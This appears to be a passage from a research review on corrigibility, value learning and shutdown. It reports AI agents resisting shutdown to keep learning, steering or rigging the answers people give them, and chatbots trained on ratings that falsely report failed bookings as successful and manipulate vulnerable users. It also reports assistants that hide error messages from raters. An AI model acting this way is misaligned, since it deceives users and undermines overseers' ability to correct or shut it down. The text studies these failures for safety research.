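| 0 | Leaves | Between −1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | Stays | Between −0.5 and 0 |
| 0.25 | Leaves | Between −0.5 and −0.25 |

Each demonstration halves the range, so after seven the agent knows θ to within 0.01. It can set a different bonus in every state, so the same seven demonstrations are enough for any number of states.

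If the agent can't choose the tasks, it learns more slowly. It acts on its best current estimate of θ, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever it makes a serious mistake. Amin and colleagues proved that the number of these mistakes has a limit, however many tasks there are. With ten unknown weights and a tolerance of 0.1, their proof gives a limit of about 1,065. They also proved that in the worst case the number of mistakes must grow with the number of weights, whichever algorithm the agent uses. These results assume that the person always acts optimally and that the true θ is in the agent's initial set.

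### What questions can't settle

An agent can gain a lot by choosing its own questions when two accounts of what someone wants agree on everything so far but disagree about a new situation. The overnight flight and the laptop are both such cases. A robot that has learned to carry a china mug low could ask about a plastic cup, to find out whether the owner cares about height or breakages.

But the garage robot can't find out whether its owner is reliable or contrary by asking about her wishes. With the method of Amin and colleagues, the agent could offer a bonus large enough to outweigh any possible θ. A reliable person would then stay and a contrary one would leave, but this test works only because the designers have told the agent that the person wants the bonus. The garage robot also needed a case where its owner's wish was already known.

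Questions also don't help if the truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses. Mindermann and colleagues tested an assistant that considered only reward functions that scored each feature separately, on users whose wishes depended on combinations of features. The questions made it confident, but it still chose badly in new situations. The assistant also couldn't learn the weight of a feature that never appeared in the situation it asked about. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that the agent could design situations as well as questions, but it could only design a situation to test a feature it already represented.

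### When the agent would rather not know

The agents above ask questions only to serve people better. An agent that acts on provisional values may have other reasons for asking or not asking. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that can either bake one cake or kill three people. It gives equal probability to two views of what is right, one that values only cakes and one that values only deaths. It can ask which is correct without penalty, and it will fully accept the answer.

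| How the agent judges the result | Value if it asks | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have after the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| By those later values, when it already knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it kills three people, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5 points. In the top row, it expects to bake a cake if told that cake is right, but it values that cake at only 0.5 points because its present values are split, so it prefers not to ask. In the middle row, it avoids this mistake by judging each result by the values it will hold by then.

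The bottom row shows a different fault. The agent can predict the answer but doesn't change its values until it hears the answer, so it can keep its current values by never asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and might sacrifice other things to get that answer. Armstrong's remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, requires that whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each view later must equal the probability it gives that view now. An agent that knows it would be told "cake" if it asked must therefore value cake already.

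The condition must also hold once the agent takes any other fact into account. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether it can make three cakes and one death or one cake and three deaths, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the harder one. The two views remain equally likely overall, so the basic condition is satisfied. But the agent would still avoid the message, because hearing it would leave the agent with one point instead of 1.5.

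Armstrong lists ways a capable agent might influence the answers it gets. It could ask a particular person, wait until someone is tired, or use ambiguous language or leading questions. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and answer its own questions.

Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that met his full condition, so he also proposed one that is indifferent to changes in its values. Whenever its values change, an adjustment to its score cancels the gain or loss it would expect from the change. Soares and colleagues' matched shutdown reward worked in a similar way. Such an agent has no reason to steer the answers, but no reason to seek them either. Designers could add a preference for learning, but Armstrong points out that this would interfere with its indifference.

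### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed these conditions into two formal properties. A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it learns on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can discover it but not change it.

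Their example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and takes the answer as final. A career in banking would earn 10 points if banking is the right goal, and a career in medicine would earn 1 if medicine is. If both parents would give the same answer but the child doesn't know what it is, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same thing whichever parent it asks. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child will ask the mother. It will do so even if asking her loses it a point whichever career is right, because 9 points is still more than 1.

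An agent that can't rig a process may still be able to influence it. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides which side it plays and should try to win for. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and Black remain equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the average doesn't change and the process isn't riggable. The agent makes the switch anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

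The researchers also tested the career example in a small grid world, where each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 and the mother was farther from the agent than the father was. They treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an agent that learned from whichever parent it asked first with an uninfluenceable agent, whose goal was set by what the mother would say if asked.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Uninfluenceable agent's reward |
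|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother to hear "banker", then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father because he is nearer, and does as he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 |

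In the top row, the ordinary agent wastes time on a question it already knows the answer to. In the second row, it avoids a question because it knows the answer.

An agent that uses Bayes' rule to learn about a fixed θ is uninfluenceable, provided that its human model accurately predicts how its behaviour affects the answers. Suppose the garage robot could word its question about the letters so that the owner says "throw them out" 95% of the time, whatever she wants. A robot that understood this would learn nothing from the answer. But a robot that predicted her reply and still took it as true would value the leading question at 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, compared with 4 for the honest one. The actual value of the leading question is 0.95 × (−10) − 1 = −10.5.

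Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. For example, if an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time, it can rig the process by writing the function itself. Designers can prevent this by telling the agent to maximise the function that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, because nothing the agent writes can change what that person would have written.

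This remedy requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The envelope also excludes anything the person learns later. If she changes her mind after seeing what the agent does, the agent will go on serving her earlier view. Designers who want to correct the process itself therefore have to accept some risk that the agent will steer their corrections.

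### Chatbots that learned to win approval

A system can learn to influence feedback even if it starts with no goal of its own. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. They treated the rating as the reward itself rather than as evidence of what users wanted, so any reply that produced a better rating counted as an improvement.

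One task was to book tickets for a user who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In other conversations, it encouraged users who wanted support for drug use or violence. The original model had rarely behaved in these ways, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

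The researchers then made most of the simulated users in the therapy-style conversations reward sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while treating the others appropriately. Their descriptions gave it clues by implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows that a developer can't rely on the majority's honest feedback to outweigh the rest. Because language models also supplied the ratings, it doesn't measure how many real people would reward such behaviour.

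Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training throughout reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the change.

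## Does an agent stay open to correction after it has learned?

Suppose an agent asks honest questions and never steers the answers. Its incentive to wait for approval depends on being unsure what people want, and every answer makes it more certain. Yudkowsky described this on Arbital as the problem of fully updated deference, arguing that such an agent will stop deferring to people once it expects to learn nothing more from them. It may also start resisting much earlier, because it can predict that it will reach that point.

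### The option of learning first

Yudkowsky begins with the case for deference. An agent thinks that any of three reward functions could be the right one, and it starts to act on the first. Its programmers reach for the shutdown button, so it rules that one out and considers the other two equally likely. It also believes that people, left to themselves, will pursue something close to whichever is right. Here are some invented scores, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result under the right reward function:

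| What the agent does | Score it expects |
|---|---|
| Acts on a compromise between the two | 0.4 |
| Shuts down and leaves people to themselves | 0.6 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which is right, then acts | 0.95 |

If the agent had only the first two options, it would shut down, even if it thought people were much less capable than it was, because they know which reward function is right. This advantage is larger when there are many conflicting candidates, and it disappears if a compromise is good enough. If the only candidates are paperclips and staples, for example, a universe with half of each will probably score better than anything people would do.

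The third option removes people's advantage, because the agent can learn what they know by watching them. The agent doesn't need to be confident of success. If a failed attempt leaves it with the compromise, learning first is better than shutting down whenever its chance of success is above (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.95 − 0.4), or about 36%. Freedman and Gleave's robot ignored a shutdown order for a similar reason, with 99 rounds left to play.

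If one of the two candidates is right, people benefit from the agent's resistance, since they get 0.95 instead of 0.6. But if they want something the agent never considered, and its final plan is worth 0 to them, the agent still expects 0.95 and resists just as firmly. Yudkowsky concludes that the agent will behave as though it had a fixed goal, the one its prior and human model would lead it to after it had seen all the evidence. It will also resist attempts to rewrite the prior or the human model, since a new one would lead to a different goal.

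More intelligence doesn't solve this, because it would help the agent learn facts about people but wouldn't give it the right rule for inferring their values from those facts. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that aliens would arrive at the same laws of probability as we did but would write a different rule.

Designers might try to remove the third option by giving the agent a prior on which people's behaviour doesn't reveal the right reward function. Yudkowsky objects that this also removes the reason to shut down. The agent deferred to people because it expected them to act differently depending on which reward function was right, and if they do, it can learn from watching them. If people would act the same way whichever function was right, with tolerable results, a more capable agent could probably find something better to do in either case.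 If no evidence could settle which function was right, the agent would average over the possibilities and treat the average as its goal.

When people go to press the button, they believe that the agent has gone wrong in a way it can't see. Yudkowsky would like the agent to believe this about itself, so that it expects acting on any conclusion it reaches, even after allowing for its hidden error, to be worse than what people would do. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one. Some decision theories can represent the traveller's position, but Yudkowsky didn't know whether any of them could be adapted to make an agent shut down.

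### Would a good prior make late correction unnecessary?

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers try to shut it down, pointing out that if they survive, they will fill the universe with good things that will at least be the right colour. The AI asks what the colour is. When they tell it red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

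Alexander also published a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, whose research group has championed assistance games. Russell objected that the AI in the story is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every reward function that wasn't about paperclips. With a broad prior, he argued, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Its final reward function might be slightly wrong, but if people still got 99.9% of what the right one would have given them, they would probably be much better off than without the AI's help. On this view, such an agent would stop accepting correction only when it no longer needed it.

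Yudkowsky answered that the agent doesn't have to be certain. It stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort of collecting it, and then acts on an average of the remaining possibilities. He expected this average to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone could currently state. The two agreed that finding a good rule would be easier than writing out human values directly. But Yudkowsky said a good rule would only help people build an AI that doesn't need correction, not one that accepts correction, so nobody could fix a mistake in the rule once the AI was running. Alexander thinks the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

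Russell's 99.9% measures what people would lose, which designers can't observe. At best they can estimate the error in the agent's model, and a small error there can do great damage. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny mistake about how much someone discounts the future can leave the learned reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

Russell also questioned the third option, staying on to observe. In the off-switch game this is an action like any other, so the agent can propose it and let people decide. He saw no problem with the agent continuing if observing is certain to be harmless. If it might do harm, the agent has its usual reason to ask, but that reason is guaranteed to hold only if people make no mistakes. An agent that thought its programmers were perfectly rational would take their order to shut down as proof that learning first was worth less than 0.6, while one that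 allows for human error could conclude that they don't realise how much it could do for them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that uncertainty about values doesn't by itself keep an agent open to correction after it has seen all the evidence. Designers would still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. This is hard to achieve, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even unlimited observation of behaviour isn't enough to find that answer without the right normative assumption. Many researchers were interested in corrigibility because they hoped to do without such a procedure. Christiano allows that uncertainty could still be useful if the limit is far away.

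### Can resistance reveal a missing hypothesis?

People's alarm is also evidence. One commenter on Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that a good Bayesian agent never stops being open to correction. If the sun stopped rising in the east, people would soon revise a lifelong belief. Similarly, if people are so frightened of an agent that it would have put the odds at a billion to one against, it should suspect that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. It should then talk to them, check that they aren't confused, and look for new explanations. The commenter thinks it unreasonable to ask for more, since no rational agent would defer forever to people who kept changing their minds.

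Bayes' rule alone won't produce this behaviour, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Designers could reserve some probability for reward functions they hadn't thought of, but the agent could still explain people's objections in other ways. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance that it is missing a hypothesis, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that someone has misled these people about its plans. If both explanations predict equally strongly that the people will keep shouting for it to stop, the odds stay at 10,000 to 1 that they were misled, however long they shout. Asking them what they know about its plans could show which explanation is right. The reply therefore works if the designers foresaw that the agent might be missing something and gave it a way to distinguish this from human error.

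### Making the agent indifferent to the button

Designers could instead try to make shutdown acceptable to the agent whatever it believes about values. Armstrong's utility indifference proposal works like the matched shutdown reward that Soares and colleagues considered. The agent has one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* treats this as a very simple case of value learning, because an observation changes what the agent pursues and the agent should have no incentive to control that observation.

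Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which action is best, so Armstrong added a bonus to the shutdown score:

bonus = best expected score from normal work − best expected score from shutting down

If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gets a bonus of 8 when the button is pressed, so it ends up with 10 either way. But the bonus also makes up for any damage the agent does to the shutdown itself. Suppose the agent can delete its shutdown routine to free some memory, which raises the value of normal work to 10.1. If someone then presses the button, the agent will keep running, which is worth −50 under the shutdown function. The bonus rises to 60.1, so the agent still gets 10.1 and gains by deleting the routine. If it instead judges the future by today's bonus, it will disapprove of its later self using a different one.

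Another version has the agent plan as though the chance of a press were always, say, 25%:

score = 0.75 × (normal score if nobody presses) + 0.25 × (shutdown score if somebody presses)

The agent now gains nothing from making a button press more or less likely, but it can gain by controlling which outcomes lead to a press. For example, it could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent plans as though the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

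Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered having the agent use the real probability of a press and look for an action that is still best given the probability that action produces. In a simple version of this rule, no such action may exist. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. If the agent expects a 10% chance of a press, its best plan is to press only if the asteroid hits. But that plan makes the chance of a press 99%, and the best plan is then to press only if the asteroid misses. That lowers the chance to 1%, which makes the first plan best again. Their full proposal has the agent ignore whatever causes a press, but Arbital reports a suspicion that the agent might then give almost no probability to what is actually happening.

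The Arbital article also questions the interruptible learners that Orseau and Armstrong studied. Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid interruptions because it can't represent them, but a more general agent probably could represent them. A comment under the article objects more broadly that indifference doesn't address the underlying problem. People want the agent to accept shutdown out of something like intellectual humility, whereas an indifferent agent has no preference about being shut down. It also learns nothing from a button press, which only switches it between two functions that its designers wrote in advance.

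### Ranking obedience above usefulness

Carey wanted a separate override that engineers could check. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead builds obedience into the agent's own goals, by giving it five objectives in order of priority:

1. Deference: it scores +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
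3. Truthfulness: it scores +1 if everything it tells people is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: it loses points for side effects on a range of other goals.
5. Usefulness: it earns a task score within fixed limits.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with the weights far enough apart that usefulness can never make up for disobedience. If deference has a weight of 10, usefulness has a weight of 1 and task scores run from −1 to 1, an agent that acts without approval loses 20 points for disobedience and can gain at most 2 for usefulness.

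Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the agent's best policy satisfies the first four objectives and then does the task as well as those objectives allow. The result doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain about values, so an agent that is sure what people want will still wait. It also holds when the person and the agent know different things. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the assistant got the best results by running legacy code without asking. Nayebi's agent would ask, and its task score would give it a reason to tell the user which code it had.

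An agent that has to learn these scores from data may get them partly wrong, and it may also plan imperfectly. In the one-round game, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or causes a harmful side effect grows at most in proportion to these errors.

Another theorem covers many rounds and any new agents that the original agent creates, which inherit its objectives. But its conditions are very restrictive. One is that the safety margin for low impact must exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rounds and M is the sum of the first four weights plus the most that the task can contribute. The margin is always smaller than the weight on low impact, and M is more than four times that weight because it also includes three larger ones. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that values each round at least a ninth as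 much as the one before.

Obedience doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm on average and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. His guarantee of a benefit in the one-round game assumes that the person stops every action that, given what she knows, looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average. A garage robot built this way would wait before touching each box, however badly it misunderstood its owner, and she would have to catch every mistake.

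In a 2026 version, Nayebi adds a penalty for actions that change the agent's objectives or get people to change them. The penalty discourages tampering, but an agent would also seem to incur it by reporting a fault in its objectives that people then fix. The agent could keep quiet and avoid the penalty without lying.

### Would a roughly corrigible agent help to fix itself?

Christiano hopes for a corrigible agent, which he defines more broadly than Soares and colleagues did. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), such an agent helps people find and correct mistakes in its design, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

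Such an agent acts on what its overseer wants in the short term, including the ability to correct it. When she presses the off switch, it stops because she wants it to stop. It doesn't need new evidence about her long-term values or a carefully balanced reward to do this. Christiano thinks even a rough model of people is enough to predict that they want a robot to switch off when they press "off" and don't want it to lie to them. He expects smarter agents to be better at such predictions.

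Christiano then argues that an agent with a slightly distorted long-term goal will build successors with the same distortion. But an agent that knows only roughly what its overseer wants also knows that she wants it to know better, so it will help her improve its understanding. Agents could therefore start with many different errors and still converge. Christiano calls this range of starting points a broad basin of attraction. In assistance games, by contrast, he thinks even a slight error in how the agent infers values could turn it against its overseer.

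If Christiano is right, designers still have to build in what a few basic corrections mean before the first one is given, but they don't need a full account of the owner's values. A garage robot with the contrary model doesn't know that its owner wants it to stop when she presses stop, so it starts outside the basin.

Potham (2025), building on work by Max Harms, proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, meaning that it aims to empower particular people to guide and correct it. Harms argues that when designers add corrigibility as a constraint on another goal, that goal gives the agent reasons to resist. The idea is almost entirely untested. Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that there had been no training runs or benchmarks for it.

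### Telling help from manipulation

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Armstrong argues that, except in a few simple cases, an agent can't be strongly corrigible unless it works out human values. He imagines an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could decide how the money is divided by choosing which pictures to put on top.

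A representative selection would be better, but it isn't always clear what counts as representative. The billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery. Should the valet coax him into admitting it? If he is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then, which version of him should decide? And if he asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity, almost any answer will shape what he comes to value.

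Armstrong thinks a machine could learn to avoid lies, threats and emotional abuse. But this would achieve little if the machine could still talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. To tell help from manipulation, it would have to compare the beliefs and values a person ends up with to the ones they should have ended up with. That requires most of the knowledge of human values that corrigibility was meant to make unnecessary. Nayebi's truthfulness objective doesn't rule out this kind of manipulation either, since every photo the valet shows is genuine.

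Christiano replied that he would ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it said it wanted to make him believe something, he would tell it to stop. If it hid its aim, it would have to keep its story consistent through all his questions, and an AI that does this is not corrigible. Armstrong answered that true statements can mislead too. For example, the valet could say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

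Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, described an AI that honestly offers to explain some moral arguments to its user, but overrates certain kinds of argument and presents them very persuasively. The user questions it, finds nothing wrong, and ends up with a mistaken view. Since the AI serves whatever he now wants, nothing corrects his view, and the basin itself has moved. Christiano accepted that the basin could move, and said the aim was for it to move in ways the user wants.

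Armstrong's argument is convincing for decisions like the choice of a charity, where the agent helps the person decide what they want. It is weaker for a stop button. The owner of the muddy robot already knows that she doesn't want it to cross the rug, and the robot needs to know little else about her to recognise that disconnecting the button isn't help. Armstrong himself thinks moderate forms of corrigibility could be useful while people work out a better way to specify their values.

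### Does the basin extend far enough?

Dai extended the worry about users in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). If people can be wrong about their own values, the people correcting an AI may be wrong about theirs. They may refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. A perfectly corrigible AI would act on those mistakes. Things would go well in the long run only if people and the AI together tended to move towards better values, which would require a basin of attraction around values too.

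Dai doesn't know whether such a basin exists. If it does, an AI that learned values directly might also be able to start slightly wrong and improve, which would weaken Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility. The agent in Yudkowsky's argument couldn't benefit from it, because that agent defends the learning rule it started with. To benefit, it would have to be able to revise that rule, as people sometimes revise their standards.

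Gillen doubts that the basin around corrigibility would fix the most important errors. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of ship only on a lake, but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and drag, but the builders need a theory of how waves and salt water damage parts to predict whether the worn ship will hold in a storm. The equivalent of the storm for an AI comes after it has run large research projects, learned from them and redesigned itself. Developers can correct every fault they see before then, but training against examples of bad behaviour may only teach the AI to pass their tests.

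A corrigible AI would want to help, but Gillen thinks it would mostly be guessing about its future self, as its developers are. A person can follow a habit sincerely until she examines it and finds that she doesn't endorse it. One commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice such a change as it happened and report it. Gillen agreed that this was possible, but thought most such changes would happen too suddenly. The commenters pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, and he agreed that an attentive pastor could sometimes intervene.

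Gillen thinks this path to advanced AI will almost certainly fail. He bases that estimate on imagining faults that no test would catch, and he admits that this could lead him to overestimate the risk. But even a cooperative agent can report only the faults it can detect. Carey's agent had predicted every choice correctly, so it would have had nothing to report, even though its software recorded two different actions as the same one.

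## Do language models already know enough about values to read corrections?

The garage robot had almost no information about its owner except when she pressed stop. A language model starts with much more. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and much of that text is about what people want, what annoys them and why they change their minds. If asked why someone stopped a muddy robot at the edge of a pale rug, the model will probably mention the mud. It might therefore have a usable human model before its first correction, without its designers having to write one.

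The garage robot learned nothing when its owner pressed stop because it thought she was equally likely to be reliable or contrary. Suppose a model trained on human text gives a 99% chance that she is reliable. After one press, its confidence that she wants to keep the box rises from 50% to 89%. The model can also use what she says. If she presses stop and shouts at the robot not to bring that thing back in, it can infer that she wants the box gone and has misjudged which way the robot is going.

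### How text breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too. People who always meant the opposite of what they wrote could have produced the same text. But pretraining doesn't require a model to decide which reading is right. It teaches the model to continue text as people would, and when people explain why someone pressed stop, they rely on shared assumptions about wants and mistakes. By learning to give similar explanations, the model picks up these normative assumptions without anyone having to list them.

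The designers themselves still assume that what people would say about the owner is a good guide to what she wants. This assumption is most likely to be wrong when her wishes are unusual, which is also where the language model in FLEX failed.

A model with a strong expectation about people in general can still learn that one person is different, if it treats her repeated corrections as evidence. Suppose it starts with odds of 999 to 1 against someone wanting her coffee right beside her laptop, and each correction is nine times as likely if she wants it there as if she doesn't. The probability it assigns to her wanting it there rises to 42% after three corrections and 87% after four. If the model instead attributes each correction to a mistake on her part, repeating it won't help.

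### Was specifying values ever the hard part?

Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had made one part of the problem look easier than Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger had expected. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its warnings about advanced AI.

Barnett distinguishes an AI that merely understands human values from a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. Such an AI might lie or stay silent, so its understanding may not help anyone else. He calls producing the function the value identification problem, and he would accept a function that judged outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.

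MIRI's researchers had often illustrated the danger with wishes that went wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. GPT-4, the leading language model when Barnett was writing, usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett concluded that it was probably on the way to an adequate solution to value identification, though he did not claim that it cared about human values.

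Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent AI to be good at predicting what people would approve of. The stories were about a different difficulty, getting the right thing into the AI's preferences. The complexity of human values makes this harder because a complicated target is harder to hit than a simple one. Defenders of this view also explain why an AI's knowledge could improve without its preferences improving. Training tends to correct false beliefs about people because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI that understands people perfectly and doesn't care about them can predict just as well as one that does.

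Barnett and MIRI are therefore mostly addressing different parts of the circularity argument, and both can be right. Barnett's case weakens the premise that designers would have to write out too much, while MIRI's reply supports the premise that the agent must already care about what corrections indicate.

If Barnett is right, the short procedure that Yudkowsky couldn't find in 2017 might be an instruction to ask a language model how good each outcome is. One critic answered that an instruction to phone a random person and ask is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves anything. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an agent can consult a language model before every action and give it all the relevant information, which would be impractical by phone. That is a real advance for a robot that has to interpret dozens of presses a day.

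Soares's objection is harder to answer. He thinks that resolving everyday dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough to pick out goals that would still be good if a very powerful AI pursued them as hard as it could. People might reach such goals after long reflection, but he expects that small flaws in a language model's imitation of that reflection would lead to large differences in the result. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) is less pessimistic. He says that choosing between what the language model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want is a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future models. Nobody has a way to run this comparison, so both views are informed guesses.

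Barnett and MIRI also mean different things by human values. Barnett means the judgements ordinary people give when asked, while MIRI's researchers usually mean something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want after ideal reflection. Barnett's meaning is more useful for understanding most corrections. To understand why its owner stopped it at the rug, a robot needs to know about mud and carpets, but it doesn't need to know humanity's extrapolated volition.

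But a model that knows people well knows both what they want and what they will approve of, and either could become its goal. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that better knowledge makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. The goal a model pursues depends on how developers train it after pretraining.

### What a rating is assumed to mean

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A low rating is a correction that comes after the model has answered.

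Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, set out the human model in this method. It is the noisy chooser again, with two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(A) − G(B))))

G is the total reward of a whole course of behaviour. Turned round, the formula gives the difference in reward from the share of raters who prefer A:

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

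If 88% of raters prefer A and β is 1, then A is worth 2 more than B. With unlimited comparisons, the ratings determine G except for a constant added to every score, and that constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. Getting the size of β wrong does little harm, as with Milli and colleagues' robot.

The sign of β does matter. If raters usually picked the worse answer, as the contrary garage owner would, A would be worth 2 less than B. Developers rule this out by assuming β is positive.

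What the model learned in pretraining doesn't change this assumption. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so its knowledge helps it extend a pattern in the ratings to answers nobody has rated. But suppose raters prefer a flattering answer 88% of the time. A reward model that fits those ratings has to score the flattering answer 2 points higher, even if its pretraining text was full of warnings about flatterers. What it learned about people in pretraining could have explained the ratings as a common weakness, but the formula treats them as evidence that flattery is better.

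### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues studied what happens when the raters choose sensibly but can't see everything. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software for a user and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. A user who sees no errors doesn't know whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure.

In this version, which uses invented numbers, the user thinks that when there are no errors, there is an 80% chance the assistant left the system alone and a 20% chance it hid a failure.

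| What happened | True value | What the user sees | What it seems worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | An error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | No error | −1 |
| Assistant left the system alone | 0 | No error | −1 |

Hiding the error makes things worse, because the user doesn't find out that anything needs fixing. But with β at 1, she will prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 95% of the time, compared with 27% if she could see everything. Suspicion doesn't help her much. Even if she thought there was a 70% chance that the assistant had hidden a failure, she would value seeing no errors at −3.5, which is still better than the −4 for a visible failure.

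Lang and colleagues replace G in the formula with the value that the rater expects, given what she sees:

value as it appears = Σ (probability she gives to each possible course of events) × (its true reward)

Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns this apparent value and then rewards whatever looks best. They proved that, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding an error. In overjustification, the agent gives up some true reward to make a good impression, as in their second example, where it fills the screen with needlessly detailed logs.

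As in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, a sensible person gives the wrong answer because she lacks a fact that the assistant has. Training on ratings adds to this problem by repeatedly rewarding the agent for producing such mistakes.

Developers could tell the learning algorithm what each rater saw and what she would have believed. Lang and colleagues found that this improved results in small experiments and that in some situations, but not all, it lets the ratings fully determine the true reward. In the table, the rater can't rate leaving the system alone and hiding a failure differently, because both show her a screen without errors. That screen seems worth −1, which fits values of 0 for leaving the system alone and −5 for a hidden failure. Values of −1.25 and 0 fit equally well, and they would make hiding failures harmless.

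The remedy also requires a good account of what raters believe, which Lang and colleagues assumed designers have. A pretrained model might supply it, since its training text includes a great deal about what people conclude from incomplete evidence. But the same knowledge would help an agent work out what to hide from raters. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to tell which users would reward harmful encouragement.

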